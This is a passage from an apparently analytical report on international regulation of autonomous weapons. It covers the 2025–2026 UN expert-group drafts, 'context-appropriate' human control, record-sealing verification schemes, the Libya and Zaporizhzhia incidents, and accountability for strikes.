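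Two measures may also fail together. If jamming has cut the link to the supervisor, a commander might rely on a geofence instead, but the geofence depends on satellite navigation, which the same enemy may also be jamming. The munition may then have neither supervision nor a working geofence. A reviewer should therefore ask what each measure needs to work, and whether a single failure would disable several.

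Not all legal duties allow this kind of exchange. Trading supervision against time makes sense when both reduce the risk that a bus appears. But the law protects each recognisably surrendering soldier individually, so a commander cannot justify shooting one by pointing out that the weapon flew for only ten minutes and so met fewer soldiers. For the same reason, cutting the number of strikes does not make an indiscriminate weapon lawful.

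### The same weapon in different hands

A large navy's crew can compare its own radar with information from other ships and aircraft, has practised with the weapon, and can usually consult a lawyer before an operation. Adjustable limits are valuable to such a crew because it knows enough to adjust them well.

A small army that buys a finished munition may have only one drone to survey the area beforehand and nobody who understands the recognition threshold. Such an army would be safer with limits built into the munition. The maker could deliver it with a strict threshold and a ten-minute limit on searches, then unlock longer searches once the buyer had trained its crews. But an army at war may refuse a weapon that a foreign company can restrict, and it has reason to fear that the company would one day restrict it under political pressure.

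Dependence on the maker also raises the question of who may change a mission. A draft clause in September allowed substantial changes to a weapon's mission parameters if a human made or authorised them. Belgium pointed out that this human could be someone working for the manufacturer who approves what the weapon proposes. According to the United Nations transcript, Belgium wanted the clause to specify a human who operates the system. The decision would then at least rest with someone who is taking part in the operation and can know what is happening on the ground.

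Allies may have different treaty duties. The United States and Türkiye are the only NATO members not party to Additional Protocol I. Nor does a shared text give allies the same duties. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Türkiye accepted the September report's "must" clauses only to the extent of its own obligations.

Suppose one state's drone finds air-defence radars and an ally's munition attacks them, but only the first state's reviewers have forbidden the munition's use in towns. The allies could apply that ban to the whole operation, which is simple but lets one state restrict everyone's weapons. Or each state could follow its own rules. The first state would then have to withhold information about radars in towns, or be sure that a person would assess each strike there.

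Armed groups are harder to regulate than states. IHL binds them in a civil war, but the Article 36 duty to review new weapons falls on states, and most groups have neither a test range nor legal advisers. Rules on area and time might influence groups that hold territory, want foreign recognition and can discipline their fighters. Such rules do not restrain a group that attacks civilians on purpose. Limits built into a weapon may hamper such a group if it captures one, unless it can remove them.

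Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, a commentary for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, suggests that without effective regulation autonomous weapons are likely to spread to many states and non-state actors. A treaty could reduce the number of finished weapons that groups might buy or capture, but it could do much less to stop a group from loading recognition software onto a commercial drone. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, Armenia asked for the report to cover the risks of these weapons being transferred or diverted to other users, and regretted that the revised draft of that date did not.

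### What does "context-appropriate" mean?

Diplomats tried to accommodate such differences with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS described this as "needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. The draft gave an open-ended list of measures states should use to ensure such judgement and control, but did not define the phrase.

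The chair had explored the phrase in a background paper for an online meeting on 28 May 2025. Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, records three questions that he put to delegations:

- Does compliance with IHL always require direct control or oversight while the weapon selects and engages targets?
- Or does the phrase acknowledge that, in certain systems or situations, people can exercise judgement and control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target?
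- Which factors should determine how much judgement and control is necessary, and when?

Australia, Brazil, France and Germany answered that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. Austria said that control is always needed, both during development and during the engagement. It added that indirect control differs in quality from direct control and need not come earlier.

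Human Rights Watch found the first two questions hard to answer because the paper did not make clear what "direct" and "indirect" meant. The paper seemed to treat a kill switch as direct control and preset limits as indirect. The four cases support this complaint. A Ukrainian drone that has lost its link is under indirect control for twenty seconds, and a weapon on the seabed for weeks. A Phalanx crew has a switch within reach, which counts as direct control but cannot stop a burst that is over before anyone reacts. It would be more informative to ask when a person last assessed the situation, what could have changed since, and whether anyone could still act on the change.

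On the third question, Ireland named the place, the type of target, and the weapon's technical abilities and predictability as factors. It thought that weapons on the open sea might need less direct control than weapons in towns, and that people must exercise more judgement where targets are hard to distinguish. France added the weapon's transparency and type of learning. The Interagency Institute, which also took part, warned that human control is meaningful only if operations stay within the speed of human thought. Applied to every strike, this condition would rule out Phalanx, so it is more reasonable as a warning against using weapons that fast where civilians are present. Delegations concentrated on the weapon, the target and the place, but the user's training and sensors also matter.

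Human Rights Watch objected that the level of human judgement and control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around". An army that starts from the context might argue that because jamming makes supervision impossible in a particular city, very little control is appropriate there. If the same army started from the control it needs, it would conclude that it cannot use the weapon in that city. Both approaches allow the ship's gun, at least at sea, but only the second reliably keeps the people-hunting weapon out of the city. The second is also closer to the law, which requires an attacker who cannot take the necessary precautions with one weapon to use another or hold off.

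The organisation also doubts that weapons stay in the places where they are safe. Defenders of cluster munitions often said that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but armies then repeatedly used them in towns. The comparison is a reasonable warning about cheap munitions that any unit can carry, but it is less convincing for equipment bolted to a ship. Phalanx was nevertheless moved from ships to Baghdad, where the army changed its ammunition to suit the city, as supporters of "context-appropriate" control would want.

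### Does each state set its own standard?

Governments that often disagree have criticised the phrase as too vague. In May 2025 Russia called it subjective, and the United States said it would lead to an approach that varies with each state and its policies. Sri Lanka warned in September 2026 that armed forces could easily invoke "operational context" to lower the threshold of control. Bangladesh worried that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make essential safeguards optional.

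The critics want different remedies. Sri Lanka asked for mandatory minimum requirements, and the United States asked for specific measures tied to existing rules. Russia told diplomats preparing the review conference that states should decide on the forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. This proposal would produce different national standards, so Russia can hardly object to such differences. Austria told the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the application of international law.

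A fixed rule that is right for one weapon will be wrong for another. The United Arab Emirates wanted the text to avoid a single model of judgement and control for all circumstances. The table supports this. If states required a working abort command until impact, they would outlaw the underwater weapon and the Ukrainian drone, even though the drone's pilot has just looked at the target. A one-hour limit on missions would make the underwater weapon useless but do little to protect people in a city, where an hour is enough time for a weapon to kill the wrong people.

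According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, the ICRC proposed that every autonomous weapon be subject to all the listed measures, though the details would vary. Canada replied that the measures are not cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances.

The four cases suggest that the ICRC's approach is workable. Phalanx has a target profile, a limited reach, a finite magazine and a switch. The underwater weapon can have a profile, a fixed position, a single torpedo and a timer, so neither would have to change much. But requirements this easy to meet exclude very little. A state could give the people-hunting weapon a profile, a boundary, a time limit and an off switch, and so meet every requirement.

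The draft required that those responsible "can" limit the weapon's effects, which the ICRC explained meant having the ability to do so, without necessarily using it. Unexpectedly, the United States thought "can" too weak, because people must actually limit the effects whenever the rules on attacks require it. But it added that stopping or neutralising a weapon is sometimes not feasible.

### A few bans and variable controls

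Many governments favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons everywhere and restrict the design and use of the rest. CCW (2025), a joint working paper that states submitted to the convention's annual meeting, calls this approach widely supported and notes growing agreement on "context-appropriate" control. The two ideas are compatible because the bans cover weapons for which no context is appropriate. A weapon can meet the definition of an autonomous weapon without being banned, so states can define the term broadly and still keep their naval guns.

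Which weapons to ban is disputed. Besides the disputed ban on unforeseeable effects, the December draft banned weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise impossible to use lawfully. A state that considers its weapon lawful would not feel bound to give it up. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The lack of control would then be a reason to prohibit the weapon, but someone would still have to decide what counts as meaningful. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons triggered by their human targets leaves less to interpretation, because it depends on what sets the weapon off.

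Under that ban, the ship's gun and the underwater weapon would remain lawful, subject to controls, and the people-hunting weapon would not. The Ukrainian drone's status would depend on its software. Pilots often chase individual soldiers, and a drone that only follows the soldier its pilot has chosen is not selecting a target. A drone that loses him and looks for another human figure would fall under the ban. A software update could therefore put two drones of the same model in different tiers.

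The second tier would still leave states wide discretion over how long, how far and under whose supervision a permitted weapon may operate. Two suggestions from the May 2025 meeting might narrow that discretion. South Korea wanted a footnote or a single page to explain the phrase if it stayed in the text, and Austria suggested an annex with examples of best practice. The annex could include the rule that a drone without a link may strike only what its pilot chose, and the rule that a naval gun may fire automatically only in directions that the crew has cleared. A state that departed from an example would have to explain why its case was different. States would need to revise the examples often, because one written for the piloted drones of 2025 would help little with drones that search for their own targets.

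## Can anyone check that the limits were set and kept?

A state might promise that its drones, once they lose the radio link, will strike only the vehicle their pilot chose. An inspector who opened one would find a camera, a small computer and a warhead, the same parts as in a drone that looks for its own targets. Only the software differs. Few armed forces would let an inspector read it, and someone could install another version after the inspector left. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024), a physicist who works on disarmament, therefore considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a weapon cannot attack autonomously. Altmann notes that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, because bomb bays and gun mounts are visible. But around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

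Limits on targets, area and time are just as hard to inspect. The roadside munition's forty-minute limit is a number in a file, and changing it to four hundred leaves no physical trace on the munition. Checking whether an army kept to its limits therefore depends mainly on records of each attack.

### What should the record contain?

The table lists what an investigator would want to see if the munition hit an armoured vehicle and killed passengers in the bus behind it.

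| Entry | What it could help to establish | Where it might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, target profile and match threshold | Whether an ambulance on the same hull was bound to match | The computer that loaded the munition |
| Search area, time limit and time of activation | Whether the munition stayed within eight square kilometres and forty minutes | The loading computer |
| Who authorised the attack, and what information they had | Whether the assessment at two o'clock was reasonable | Headquarters |
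| Camera images, match score and rejected objects | What the software reacted to at 2.25 | Only on the munition, unless it sent them before impact |
| Abort commands | Whether anyone tried to stop the attack, and whether the command arrived | The console for commands sent; the munition for commands received |

The entry on information should include how old the information is. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Military Times* investigation of an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. The investigation found that the likely cause was old data in the Maven targeting system, which still classified the school as a military compound. The missile was not autonomous, but the user of an autonomous weapon could also rely on old data when drawing a search area.

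The record should include the objects that the software rejected, because they show how close it came to striking something else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers of AI agents in general log the plans an agent rejected as well as its inputs and outputs.

The images and match score are usually destroyed with the munition. The munition could transmit them first, during its dive, which takes about ten seconds. A compressed image of 100 kilobytes takes 0.8 seconds to send at one megabit per second, but 80 seconds at ten kilobits per second, and nothing arrives if the link is jammed. A crash-proof recorder like an airliner's would be too heavy for a small drone, and the enemy would probably find it first.

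An army can nearly always preserve a weapon's settings by copying them before launch, but it often can't preserve a record of why the weapon matched an object to its target profile. The place and time of the explosion give outsiders some evidence of whether the weapon kept to its area and time limits, but they can't work out from the blast site how close a match the weapon required.

### Checks by the army, a court or other states

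The army that used the weapon has the best access to the evidence but also the most reason to be lenient. Its reviewers can compare the weapon's log with drone footage of the wreckage and report an error, such as a strike on a tractor, before the same software repeats it. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. It would not require weapons to keep a log, and without one investigators may have little to examine.

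A court or commission of inquiry is more independent but has to get the evidence from someone else. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the same problem with AI systems generally, where outside investigators often depend on the provider's voluntary cooperation. The UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine could not reach a conclusion about Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas. It had no access to the territory and feared for the safety of witnesses, and the Russian side did not answer its questions, according to a United Nations report.

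The commission did reach conclusions about Russian short-range drones along the Dnipro. Ukrinform's *UN Commission* reports that the commission inferred the attackers' intention from the circumstances of the strikes. A pilot who follows a cyclist on a screen and then strikes has shown what he intended. Intention would be harder to infer from the same strike by an autonomous weapon, because its software may have misidentified the bicycle.

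Parliamentary committees might also be able to check whether the limits were set and kept. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that democracies already have oversight bodies that receive secret operational material. Such a body could examine logs that its own country's army would never publish, but not the logs of other countries.

States want to know whether their opponents are cheating, and past arms control agreements give them limited grounds for confidence. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) observes that states do respect some rules without such checks, including the ban on blinding lasers. But a blinding laser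 leaves injuries that doctors can recognise, while survivors of a drone strike usually can't tell whether a pilot was watching.

### Sealing the evidence

Gubrud and Altmann wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want to ban autonomous weapons. Their proposed treaty would still allow remotely controlled weapons, so each state would need a way to prove afterwards that a person had ordered an attack. The procedure has five steps:

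1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, computes a *hash* of the record. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The box stores the hash with the time of the command.
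3. The console sends the hash and the time over the radio link to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes.
5. If they have doubts about an attack, they ask the state for the record, compute the hash again and compare the two.

If the hashes match, nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it. The command must have come before the shot, and the console's code on the weapon is evidence that the two were in contact. In 2024 Altmann added that inspectors could wait some months, until the data no longer mattered to the fighting. They could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. A weapon that destroys itself would send its data to the control station before impact,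 though Altmann says the rules for such weapons still need to be devised.

With some changes, the scheme could also cover autonomous weapons that a treaty permits within limits. The loading computer would seal the mission file before launch and immediately send its hash to the inspectors. If the munition hit a village outside its search area, the army couldn't redraw the area afterwards without being caught. This would work even if jamming cut the link a minute after the hash was sent.

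A short mission file also needs a long random number added before it is hashed, so that an enemy who obtains the hash can't work out the contents by guessing. If the file contained only a time limit between 1 and 60 whole minutes, for example, the enemy could hash all sixty values and see which one matched.

### Secrecy, forgery and cost

Armies will object that the records would reveal how they fight. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the state keeps the data, and that anyone who stole the inspectors' database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is a little too optimistic, because the time stamps would reveal when and how often each console was used to attack.

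The state also has to hand over the record if inspectors ask for it. Arms control researchers have looked for ways to avoid this. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes states lodging sealed data about their warheads, then using *zero-knowledge proofs* to show that the data obey a rule without revealing them. An army might similarly prove that a recorded strike position lay inside the sealed search area without disclosing the position or the area.

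Proving that recognition software ran as declared takes a lot of computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites 803 seconds to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. A munition's software is much smaller, and the army could compute the proof after the battle, so the delay need not rule out such proofs.

Forgery is a harder problem because a hash protects a record only after someone has sealed it, and an army could feed the console a staged video before then. *A-Tag* (2026) addresses a similar weakness in digital signatures, which don't prove that a human was present when a device signed. Its system checks for a live person before a secure chip signs, but an operator who presses "yes" at every prompt would also pass that check.

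If 1% of an army's records were false and inspectors could recognise a false one, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one, by the same arithmetic as for test trials. But an army could also leave attacks out of its records, and sampling the records would not reveal those. Inspectors would have to start from strikes that witnesses or satellites had documented and ask for the matching records. If an army hid 100 strikes and outsiders had an independent 5% chance of documenting each one, they would have a 99.4% chance of documenting at least one (1 − 0.95^100), though the army could still deny that the drone was its own.

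Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expected inspections and national intelligence to expose any cheating large enough to be a strategic threat. Smaller programmes are easier to hide. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024, and the public learned of it two years later from a drone maker. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The count is not enough to tell whether the soldiers were wounded or trying to surrender when the drones struck.

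Altmann considers the extra cost negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. This is convincing for large drones, but a sealed box with a hypothetical price of $50 would add 10% to the cost of a $500 drone. Putting the box in the loading computer, which may prepare thousands of drones, would be cheaper.

States may also fear losing a military advantage. The 2013 scheme needs a working communications link at the moment of attack, so it would rule out attacks while the link is jammed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a control system that completes some of its checks when the link returns and records each verdict alongside the name of the officer who approved the plan. This could work for a vessel that resurfaces after three weeks, but not for a munition that does not return.

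If only one side keeps its limits, it may be at a disadvantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether chips that can prove what they compute might verify how drones make decisions. It acknowledges that either side could stop the verification and break its commitments at any moment, but argues that the arrangement could be stable if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. Such stability is more plausible between rivals at peace than in a war one side is losing. The paper also leaves open whether treaty commitments can become rules that a machine can check, which is possible for a geographic boundary but not for a ban on "excessive" civilian harm.

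Altmann suggests that states could start before any treaty exists by having a trusted intermediary hold the hashes and confirm that recordings are authentic. An army accused of an unlawful strike could then use the recordings to clear itself.

### Libya, 2020

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, in the final report sent with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel wrote that when forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from around Tripoli in 2020, convoys and fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon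 Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the ICRC, reproduces the passage.

The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit whom. The panel described how the systems were programmed, but not a particular attack in which one chose a person as a target without an operator. It reported significant casualties but didn't attribute any to a Kargu-2, and the offensive also involved howitzers and rockets. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that the remains of a Kargu-2 were found there, but that it was unclear who had deployed the drones. The remains are good evidence that the drone was in Libya, but not that it was operating autonomously.

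The manufacturer, STM, has advertised machine-learning software that responds to targets including people, but Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM denied its drones could strike autonomously after the UN report came out. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* notes that the UN panel gathered its evidence mostly from a distance, through testimony and social media, because of the fighting and the pandemic. Without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, it is hard to see how anyone could have established that they flew autonomously. The use of an autonomous weapon in Libya therefore remains possible but unproven.

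### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

Investigators had much better evidence after a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports the findings of a forensic team, drone experts and Ukrainian officers. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and each carried a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. Officials said the computer was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the code for recognising targets such as propane tanks. They concluded that people had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and left it to choose its exact target there.

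A drone without an antenna might be flying to preset coordinates, so the target-recognition code is the strongest evidence of autonomy. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article, points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article; officials showed the reporters two other drones. Kramer also writes that the fatal drone hit a wall while trying to navigate towards the station, so it may have killed three people before it selected any target.

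The published account also does not identify who programmed the drone or approved the attack. But if the investigators read the code correctly, people trained the drone to strike propane tanks and sent it to a petrol station, which is normally a civilian object. Those people could hardly blame the software for choosing a civilian target. Future investigators may learn less, because Russia could encrypt the drone's computer.

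### Is anyone responsible?

After the deaths on the bus, the roadside commander could say the plan was to hit six parked vehicles, and the engineers could say they had never heard of the road. The software cannot commit a crime. Critics call this a responsibility gap. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, describes accountability as spread across programmers, commanders and manufacturers.

Part of the gap is a lack of evidence. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. Suppose one commander sees a marked ambulance in drone footage, knows that the munition will attack it, and releases the munition anyway. Another releases the same kind of munition without seeing an ambulance or having any reason to expect one. If an ambulance is destroyed each time, the two strikes look the same, and a court could tell them apart only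 with a record of what each commander knew.

Better records would not help where the facts are clear but nobody had the intent or knowledge that a crime requires. Article 28 of the Statute holds commanders responsible for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that the delay between authorising an attack and carrying it out lets a commander deny knowing what the system did. The paper also questions whether knowing a system's documented capabilities is enough, because a fast system may give no warning before it does harm.

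That argument matters less when a commander personally activates the weapon. The ICRC considers the attack the commander's own and holds that it begins at activation, so a prosecutor could ask what the commander knew then without relying on Article 28. The gap is more serious when a general approves a whole programme and a junior soldier launches each munition without understanding it. Ordinary weapons can also kill by mistake without anyone committing a crime, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

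Holding the state responsible is easier, because international law attributes the conduct of its armed forces to it, whoever or whatever carried out the attack. Someone still has to prove that the weapon belonged to that state and that the attack broke the law. Courts can sometimes rely on circumstantial evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines that damaged two British warships in Albanian waters, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

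The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. Victims would no longer have to prove what a commander was thinking, but they would still have to show whose weapon it was, which was unclear in Libya.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) goes further in claiming that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This is too strong for states, which can owe compensation for a weapon that nobody controlled. The claim is more persuasive for individuals, because a court can hardly convict a commander of intending an effect that nobody could foresee. The army could still discipline the commander for releasing a weapon without finding out what it would do, and the main evidence would be the record of what the commander had read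 and seen beforehand.

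## Which measures have governments accepted?

Governments have accepted, in some form, most of the measures discussed so far, but no treaty on autonomous weapons obliges them to apply any. The main common text is a non-binding report that the expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Some states have more detailed rules of their own, which they can change without other states' agreement.

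### How the list grew and shrank

The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In May 2023, the expert group adopted a report under which states were to limit the types of target and the duration and geographical scope of an operation, and to train operators. Later that year the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which the chair attempted to do in his rolling text. By the last day of the talks, more than 70 states supported the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

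The table follows nine measures through three texts. The middle column paraphrases the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS. The last column relies on statements by the chair and Türkiye, and on the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, which compared the published report with the June 2026 draft. "Apparently still there" means the measure was in earlier drafts and the magazine does not list it among the deletions.

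| Measure | 2023 report | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Limit them | Limit them, and strike only "military objects" | Limit on types apparently still there |
| Area | Limit it | Limit it, and keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter | Apparently still there |
| Duration | Limit it | Limit it | Apparently still there |
| Number of strikes | No separate limit | Limit it | Gone |
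| Changes to mission parameters | Not on the list | No significant change by the weapon without human intervention | Accounts conflict |
| Deactivation | Not on the list | Timely deactivation and/or a self-destruction or similar mechanism | Apparently still there |
| Predictability | Not on the list | Users can adequately anticipate the effects | Use and anticipated effects "can be understood" |
| Legal review | In the group's guiding principles of 2019 | States "should" review new weapons and significant modifications | States "must" review new weapons, within their own obligations; clause on modifications gone |
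| Training | Train and instruct operators | Train operators and the chain of command | Apparently still there |

The list of measures was longest shortly before the talks ended. According to a United Nations transcript, Austria told diplomats preparing the review conference that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It still called the result a solid basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

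### Targets, area, duration and number of strikes

Limits on targets, area and duration have lasted longest. Governments can accept them easily because none of the texts sets a figure for them. The December draft was also cautious, listing them among the measures that states "should" use.

The draft once had a firmer limit that restricted targets to "military objects", but it was gone by August 2026, when the ICRC proposed restricting targets to military objectives by nature. A state can therefore comply with the remaining limit by naming almost any type of target, including a type of lorry that civilians also drive.

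The June draft included a limit on how many engagements a weapon could carry out autonomously, but 한겨레21 found no such limit in the published report. The omission makes no difference for a munition with one warhead, but it leaves governments without an agreed text that recommends a cap for guns or reusable drones.

Even the measures that remained may be optional. The chair's draft of 3 September added the words "as feasible" to the paragraph on exercising human judgement. According to that afternoon's United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into a "discretionary operational preference", and Stop Killer Robots feared that states would read the measures as an optional menu. The list was already optional in December, because it said only what states "should" do. But the wording still matters because the next group will probably start from this list, and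 it is harder to make optional measures obligatory than to keep existing obligations.

### Changes during a mission, and switching off

Under the June draft, a weapon could not substantially change its targets or mission parameters unless a human made or approved the change. The clause on mission parameters was meant to stop cases such as the roadside munition finding nothing in its eight square kilometres and its software widening the search to include the next village. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to retain this safeguard, along with the ability to deactivate the weapon.

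It is unclear whether the clause survived. 한겨레21 reports that it is missing from the report published on 14 September. But on 4 September, hours before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to still let a weapon act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. It gave self-protection and navigation as examples, according to the United Nations transcript. This suggests that the paragraph still dealt with the clause's subject.

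There are two plausible explanations. Delegations may have struck out the clause that night, since Türkiye was speaking about "the paragraphs we agreed on so far" and the chair then adjourned until half past seven in the evening because the text still needed work. Or they may have kept a weaker version, which the magazine counted as a deletion because it no longer required a human to make or approve each change. The magazine described the text after its adoption, and Türkiye's delegates had the paragraph in front of them a few hours earlier, but neither account is strong enough to settle which explanation is right.

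If a weaker clause survived, a commander could, under Türkiye's reading of it, authorise a very large search area at the start and let the software choose smaller areas within it. The munition could then move from the trees to the village without a new decision by a person.

There are no reports that the group dropped deactivation. The United States had objected to requiring deactivation "in a timely manner", so the final wording may be looser than the December wording.

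### Predictability, legal review and training

Italy had defended "traceable" and "explainable", two of the four disputed words the group dropped, as safeguards against unintended engagements. It argued that people who understand how a system reaches its results can better find and correct its biases. Moon A-young, who followed the session in Geneva for the South Korean peace group Peacemomo, told 한겨레21 that without these words there is less basis for tracing what went wrong in an accident.

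The remaining requirement is that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons can be understood. That still calls for some predictability, because nobody can understand anticipated effects without first anticipating them. Traceability is no longer required, since a commander can fully understand a munition that keeps no log.

This requirement also supports the case for training. Under the December draft, states were to ensure, through testing and training, that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. States that accept this aim have little reason to oppose training, which was already on the list in 2023.

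Legal review came out with a stronger verb and a narrower scope. The December draft said that states "should" conduct reviews. By 3 September this had become "must", and the United States, Türkiye and India each tried to soften it:

- The United States would have deleted "must", leaving a reference to what states do in accordance with their legal obligations.
- Türkiye wanted to restore the words "as appropriate" and remove a phrase taken from Article 36, because it has not joined the Protocol.
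- India would have inserted "existing" before "obligations".

Panama replied that the draft already accounted for differences between states because it referred to their obligations under applicable international law. The draft still contained the word "must" the next day, when Türkiye made its statement with the reservation that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations. The stronger verb may therefore add no duty for a state outside the Protocol.

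The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may affect what reviewers have to examine. Earlier drafts described weapons and technological components that were "functionally integrated", while the adopted version describes a combination "operating together". Sari illustrates the old wording with a weather station that may supply data to a missile battery (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The two are not functionally integrated, because the battery can fire without the station. The new wording is looser. In a network where one sensor spots a target, a computer elsewhere checks it and a third unit fires, the combination may change from one attack to the next, and any component that can contribute might need a legal review.

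The chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and is not sure that states intended the wider result. The concern is reasonable, but a reviewer could address it by examining how the weapon responds to each kind of input it is likely to receive, without treating the sources of that input, such as weather stations, as weapons.

### Who wanted the deletions?

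Besides the limit on the number of strikes, much of the argument in the final week was about four groups of words. The next table compares the stated reasons, taken from the United Nations transcripts and 한겨레21.

| What disappeared | Reasons against it | Reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Israel: the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm. United States: another clause already required lawful use | Austria: the ban reflects existing law and had long been in the text |
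| Clause against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Russia: a legal review would already have stopped them | Austria: the clause follows from the duty of review. Germany: it is an integral part of future negotiations |
| Review of modified weapons | Russia: redundant. United States: could not accept the chair's version | Brazil: "absolutely central" |
| "Predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" | Russia, India and Israel: some or all of the terms lack a clear meaning | Italy: traceability and explainability help to prevent unintended engagements |

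The United States and Israel both wanted changes to the paragraph containing the first ban, but for nearly opposite reasons. The United States argued that the ban merely repeated a rule found elsewhere in the text, while Israel thought the word "anticipated" would add a condition that the law does not contain. A state could reasonably hold either view, but if the United States was right, the ban would have placed no new obligation on Israel.

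The objectors also did not always act together, and some wanted to add to the text. Russia wanted to restore a phrase saying that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". The United States resisted because some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, do depend on the technology. Russia also proposed adding a passage from the group's 2019 report on the risks of civilian casualties, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists. India wanted the text to cover the risk of diversion to other users.

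The argument over the verb "prohibit" was partly about what should come next. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", which it called a change of style. India sympathised and also wanted to drop "in all circumstances". Norway conceded that the two versions meant more or less the same thing, but wanted the word "prohibition" because it better reflected the two-tier approach. Switzerland pointed out that the CCW's preamble already refers to prohibiting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

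Varella reports that Belgium warned in March against deleting paragraphs for the sake of consensus. In September, Panama supported Spain and others who could not agree to requests for so many deletions after three years of discussion, yet they let the text through. By 3 September the draft no longer included the clause on making and acquiring unlawful weapons, and New Zealand, Chile, Germany, Cuba and Sri Lanka expressed regret or concern. New Zealand was still open to supporting the text if it stayed intact as a package. Germany said that nothing in the draft would keep it from joining consensus, but stated for the record that it would raise the subject again.

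Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that agreement would be hard to reach if anyone weakened the text further. The text was then weakened, but Norway did not block the report. The paragraph on legal review was number 38 that afternoon and number 37 in Türkiye's statement the next day, so one paragraph before it had been removed, probably the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects.

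This choice was defensible because the report only supplied elements for later work, as Denmark and Norway both stressed, and a state can propose a deleted clause again. Without a report, those who wanted a treaty would have had no agreed text to take to the review conference. But the objectors also learned that they could obtain deletions in the last week by holding out, and the next negotiation will work by consensus too.

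### The review conference of November 2026

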